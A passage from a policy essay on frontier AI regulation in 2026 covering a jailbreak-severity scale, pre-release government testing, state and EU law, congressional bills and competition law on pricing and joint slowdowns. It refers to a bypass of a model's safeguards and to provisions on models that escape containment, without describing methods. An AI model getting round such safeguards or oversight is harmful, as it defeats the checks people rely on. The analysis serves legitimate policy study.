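Anthropic and the government had disagreed about how serious the bypass was, and the industry had no common way to settle the question. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, Anthropic began drafting a scale with four criteria:

- **Capability gain.** How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models?
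- **Breadth.** For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
- **Ease of weaponisation.** How much skill and effort does it take to turn the jailbreak into a real attack?
- **Discoverability.** How easily can someone get hold of the method?

The Amazon bypass would presumably score low on capability gain, because weaker models matched it. This criterion applies the marginal-risk argument to jailbreaks and has the same weakness, since each developer can excuse a gap by pointing to other developers.

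How users combine the four scores also matters. A hypothetical jailbreak that scores 10 out of 10 for capability gain and breadth but 1 for ease and discoverability averages 5.5, the same as one with middling scores throughout. But if somebody posts the first method online with working instructions, its last two scores could jump to 10 overnight, and a developer that relied on the average would have started responding too late. Anthropic promises to act immediately on the most severe class of jailbreak, which includes one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, but the decisions are harder before a jailbreak reaches that point.

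Anthropic also promised to give designated agencies early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. The agencies can test both the model and its safeguards, with help from Anthropic's technical staff. The company will share significant jailbreaks and its fixes for them with the government, and contribute computing power to official research. Earlier access might have revealed the Amazon bypass before the launch, but testers can't find everything, and the government could still have judged its importance differently.

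### Voluntary testing under the June order

Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed an executive order on the same subject, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order requires agencies to develop classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to select those partners.

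The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or approval in advance. Lutnick imposed a licence requirement soon afterwards by using export-control law instead. The order also covers only hacking ability, so a model that was excellent at biology but mediocre at breaking into computers would not be covered.

A May draft would have allowed up to 90 days' access, while some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. If a model leads its developer's range for only four months, as GPT-5 did, a 90-day delay would take up three quarters of that time, a 30-day delay a quarter, and a 14-day delay about an eighth. The loss could be much smaller, because a developer can run its own final tests at the same time as the government.

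The order doesn't name CAISI. It lets the NSA decide which models are covered and gives the Secretary of Commerce a consulting role through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI. CAISI still tests models by agreement with their developers, as it did with Fable 5, but it can't block a launch.

In September, Trump and the heads of six companies agreed on further voluntary promises, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which centres on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies set dates for these promises in December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026,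 and to have minimum standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing any work, so a company could meet the deadline for hiring them by signing a contract.

### What the law requires at release

The laws that apply to a launch are more definite, but none of the main ones requires a developer to get permission first.

| Law | In force in December 2026? | Disclosure | Risk judgement | Permission |
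|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | Published framework, and a report with each new model | The developer assesses risk and sets its own limits | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, but takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes. Duties began in August 2025 and enforcement in August 2026 | Mostly to regulators and to companies that build on the model | The developer must assess and reduce systemic risks | No, but the European Commission can order a withdrawal |

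California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, the same figures OpenAI uses in its second framework.

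The state sets no limit on acceptable risk, so a developer with a lenient framework can comply by following it. But the law makes a voluntary document enforceable, because a company that breaks its own published rules can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that amount about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Bad publicity and lawsuits are probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

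New York's legislature first passed a bill that would have forbidden developers to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. New York will require incident reports within 72 hours and create an office to oversee developers. Illinois has also passed a law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

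The EU requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Developers can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model by the time it goes on sale, and to proceed only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

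The developer still writes the criteria for what is acceptable, but the Commission can demand information, test the model, and restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a developer with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, which is enough to change a launch decision.

### Four proposals in Congress

According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. By December 2026, members of Congress were proposing to go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department. Anthropic had circulated a weaker draft of its own, which Politico published in October.

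| Proposal | Who evaluates | Standard | Who can block a model | How a developer could challenge a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Commerce Department | Sue the department |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval before every release of an advanced model | Commerce Department, by withholding approval | Sue the department |
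| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government staff working inside the companies | Safety standards set by the government | Secretary of Commerce | Sue the department |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators that certify themselves | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 people killed or seriously injured | A federal court, at the department's request | Contest the request, then appeal to a higher court |

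The last column is based on the assumption that ordinary US administrative law would apply to the three bills. Under that law, a judge can overturn an agency's decision if it is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's powers. Congress could write a faster or narrower form of court review into any of the bills. Under the three bills, the developer would have to sue while its model was off the market, whereas Anthropic's draft would keep the model on sale until the government won in court.

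Anthropic's draft has other features that make a block unlikely. The judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft doesn't tell the judge to weigh the harm from leaving the model on sale. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. But he says its provisions on company security and on models that escape containment are better than those in the original FRONTIER Act.

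Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would let developers pay their evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The payment rule would stop a developer from withholding a fee after a bad report, but not from hiring a more lenient evaluator next time. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, expects auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

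The SAFE AI Act would do the most to limit developers. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require a minimum level of human oversight, which would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Anthropic released Mythos Preview, Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 in about eight months, so models could easily advance two or more generations before those measures take effect.

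The proposals also differ over state laws. An early draft of what became the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought that draft was the best federal framework yet proposed but that overriding state laws made it harmful on balance. None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws. Anthropic's draft would, though the company has promised to rewrite that part. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were also discussing a bill in September that would override state AI laws, create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

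The proposals could have led to different outcomes for Fable 5. A judge applying Anthropic's standard would probably have refused to block the model, because weaker models could do the same thing. Under the MONITOR Act, Fable 5 could not have gone on sale without approval. But Anthropic and others had worked on the safeguards for thousands of hours before Amazon found the bypass, so official approval might not have prevented the problem. The government would also have needed a rule for handling flaws found after approval.

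### The case for outside approval

Developers bear only part of the harm their models might cause, and they currently judge their own evidence, which is a strong argument for giving someone else a say in releases. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, and dozens of allies made this argument in a letter asking Senate leaders for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. Whether government approval of releases would improve on the present system depends largely on how well a government could run the approval process.

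Staffing is a serious problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a release gate can constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI has the people and tools to keep up. Suppose five developers each release six models a year, and each review takes as long as the 11 weeks METR spent studying automated research at Anthropic. The 30 reviews would take 330 weeks of work, which would require about seven teams working all year. A government can afford that, but it may have trouble hiring the teams because the developers want the same people and can pay them far more. The institute thinks that, with only about five leading developers, direct government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors.

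A shortage of staff slows reviews, which could delay defensive uses as well as profits. Congress could set a deadline for each review, but it would then have to decide what happens if the agency misses it. Automatic approval would let a developer benefit from overwhelming the agency with paperwork, while keeping the model blocked would let an understaffed agency stop a launch by doing nothing. A reasonable compromise would allow restricted release to defenders after the deadline but block general release until the agency decides.

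Officials could misuse a licensing law for political ends, but that is a weaker argument against such a law after the June directive, when the government stopped a model with a private letter, undisclosed reasons and very limited scope for appeal. A law with published standards, written reasons and a right to go to court would give officials less freedom than they had in June, as long as it also stopped them from using export controls to bypass it. If its standards were vague, the law would give officials another way to punish a company that had fallen out of favour.

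Approval also favours large firms because much of its cost is fixed. If preparing an application costs $10 million, that is about 0.06% of Anthropic's quarterly revenue but half the annual revenue of a company that earns $20 million. Lawmakers can reduce this effect by covering only the largest developers. The original FRONTIER Act had duties that varied with a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But a law limited to the largest developers would not cover a dangerous model built by a small company, which becomes more likely as the cost of reaching a given capability falls. An American approval requirement also can't stop a foreign developer from publishing a model's weights.

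The case for outside approval is strongest for models that clearly exceed anything already available, because a mistake with one could do the most damage and there are few enough launches to review properly. The case is weak for routine successors and price cuts.

### Who supervises token prices

None of these laws and bills gives a regulator power over token prices. An AI developer can change its prices overnight, whereas in many places an electricity company needs a public commission to approve what it charges. General law still applies, so a seller that lied about how many tokens a customer had used would be committing fraud or breaking consumer-protection rules.

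A high price is not illegal in itself in the United States, even for a monopolist. EU law can treat a dominant company's excessive prices as an abuse, but the authorities rarely bring such cases. Selling below cost can break US law if the company has a realistic prospect of recovering its losses later by raising prices. For tokens, the result could depend on what counts as cost, because a price that easily covers the electricity and machines used to run a model may fall far short of covering its training.

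Competition law is strictest about agreements between rivals. In the United States, rivals that agree on prices break the law whatever their reasons, and the people involved can go to prison. The matching list prices of OpenAI and Anthropic are legal if each company made its own decision, even after reading the other's public price list. Identical prices alone don't prove an agreement, so an investigator would look for messages, meetings or behaviour that made sense only if the companies were cooperating.

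Companies have more freedom to agree on safety standards. US courts usually weigh a standard's benefits against its harm to competition, and a shared scale for scoring jailbreaks should pass easily if the companies don't discuss prices or launch plans. But established firms may write a standard to exclude a rival. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a standards meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of a safety code, and the US Supreme Court refused to shield them from liability. Developers of hosted models could similarly exclude open-weight models by writing a standard that requires continuous monitoring of every user, which no open-weight model could meet.

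An agreement to delay releases carries much more legal risk. If two leading developers agreed to hold back their next models for three months, customers would have to keep using older ones, and neither company would need to cut prices to compete with the other's new model. A court could treat this as an agreement to restrict output, and it might not accept safety as a defence. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. It ruled that courts can't excuse an agreement because competition itself is supposedly harmful.

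Competition law can also protect safety. In 1969, the US Justice Department sued the major American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. AI developers that secretly agreed to cap their spending on safeguards would be doing much the same thing.

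Companies that want a joint slowdown have some legally safer options. Each can announce its own conditions for a release and decide alone whether to keep to them. They can lobby together for a law, and US courts protect such lobbying even when the law would limit competition. They can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. US courts have long held that informal government approval doesn't make an illegal agreement legal, so the voluntary White House commitments would give little protection to companies that used them to coordinate launch dates. If CAISI controlled the pace of releases under something like the SAFE AI Act, companies would be obeying the law and wouldn't need an agreement with their rivals.
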